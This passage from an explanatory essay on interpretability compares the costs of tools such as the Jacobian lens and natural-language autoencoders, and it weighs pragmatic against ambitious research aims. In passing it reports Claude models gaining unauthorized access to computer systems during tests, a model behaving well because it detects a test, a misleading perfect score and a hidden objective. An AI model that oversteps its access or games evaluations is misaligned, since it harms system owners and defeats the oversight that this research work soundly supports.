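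$$J_\ell h_\ell = 3 \times (0.2,\ 1) + 1 \times (0,\ 0.5) = (0.6,\ 3.5)$$

and the Jacobian lens reads "France". The model might be on its way to naming the capital and still be thinking about the country.

Averaging keeps the lens simple, but Anthropic explained in its October 2026 update that some token positions produce very noisy results, which spoil an average that counts every position equally. Its fellows made an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly exclude the bad groups. Both versions can show only single words, so they suit a thought like "France" better than one like "the user's first language is probably Russian".

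### What the newer tools cost

The lens is small. At the residual stream width of 8,192 assumed earlier, $J_\ell$ has 67 million entries, about 8,000 times fewer than the largest Sonnet dictionary. Autoencoders that write text are much larger than the lens.

| Tool | What a team has to make | Example of the cost | Work to read one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | One difference of activations | Two prompts for Sonnet 4.5 | None (it edits instead) |
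| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | About an hour on eight GPUs for a rough lens on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model | One or two matrix multiplications |
| NLA | Two altered copies of the model | 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs for Gemma 3 27B, after the initial training on summaries | About 500 tokens of new text |
| Cross-layer transcoder | A dictionary spanning all layers | An estimated 3,844 H100 hours for Gemma 2 9B | One pass through the encoders |

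The NLA run comes to 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for the transcoder, on a model three times as large, though an NLA covers only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA may be too expensive for the largest models.

The main expense of an NLA is running it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, writing 500 tokens takes roughly 35 trillion multiplications, while the encoder of the largest Sonnet dictionary would need about 275 billion. The team found it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens, and conversations in real audits are often longer. An SAE program therefore spends most of its money before it produces any findings, whereas an NLA's costs grow with each question.

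The papers on the two new tools have 20 and 16 authors, compared with 26 for the Sonnet dictionaries. The tools' origins are better evidence of the staff they need. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method while in Anthropic's fellows program, and a researcher named Chalnev independently developed something very similar. Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, had Claude Fable run a series of experiments with the lens on open models almost by itself. That is a reason for caution about the results, but few people could have tried anything similar with a dictionary for Claude in 2024. Checking still takes a lot of work, since each NLA finding about Opus 4.6 needed a second method to support it.

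### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

In the AI Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to the post's whole approach to reasoning about impact. The commenter argued that important scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. A second commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that such steps could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever fully solves the problem.

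The examples of Newton and Darwin are less persuasive than they sound, because they leave out the curious people who got nowhere. DeepMind's researchers had spent months improving their dictionaries on a measure that was almost uninformative, and the first commenter offers no way to notice when that is happening. But Nanda and colleagues concede in the post that they don't want ambitious work to stop. They call it one bet among several and say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. OpenAI has continued a version of this work with Leo Gao's weight-sparse models, although DeepMind's team saw no sign that such models would become efficient enough to use as frontier models.

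The critique *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises an objection that seems stronger. Interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods don't, so if researchers judge both by results on the same tasks, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. The critique singles out NLAs as failing by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the verbalizer can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit both faults. Their answer is in effect the case of the Russian replies, in which an unreliable tool produced a hypothesis that they could confirm with other evidence. That is a good answer for problems that leave traces in the training data or in behavior, but it is less useful for a model that behaves perfectly because it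 detects a possible test.

Cammarata disputes that the ambitious approach failed. If most neurons are readable, the disappointing results are evidence of a problem with dictionaries rather than with the aim, and AI agents could now study neurons and circuits at a scale impossible in 2020. Shone and Dunlap have already used neurons to test methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them appear to hide it instead.

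If Cammarata is right about neurons, one of DeepMind's reasons for changing course no longer holds. Others still do, such as models that compensate for damage and behavior that unfolds over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Researchers would still have to turn a list of 286,000 readable neurons for each token into an explanation of why an agent broke into a server. Until someone shows how to do that, it seems reasonable for a lab to keep most of its interpretability staff on audits and a few on complete reverse engineering.

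The strongest reason to keep those few is that current tools can reveal a problem but can't show that there isn't one. Nanda described the old hope as reverse engineering a model completely enough to be sure it contained no deception. He considered this too narrow a picture of how interpretability could help, and it is, but none of the tools in the table above can provide that certainty.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

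In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for the field that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (Longterm Wiki's wording). The deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

Interpretability has begun to help researchers detect some problems. They have used it to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading and to trace the language switching in Opus 4.6 to bad data. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues could say only that their features might become useful for safety.

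Doing this reliably is much further off. The NLA that exposed the hidden objective would have missed the central idea if it had been applied to another layer, and the measure of test awareness missed suspicions that Opus had written down. The task is also getting harder, because each generation of models does more of its thinking without writing it down.

Detecting a problem, by whatever method, also doesn't mean that a company has dealt with it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in earlier reports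 on its models.

The share of problems that the tools catch is unknown, because no one has a complete list of the problems in a production model. The nearest substitute is to plant known faults in many different models and count how many are found by an auditor who hasn't been told what they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' benchmark had only one such model, and its fault was already well known to the people who built the tools.
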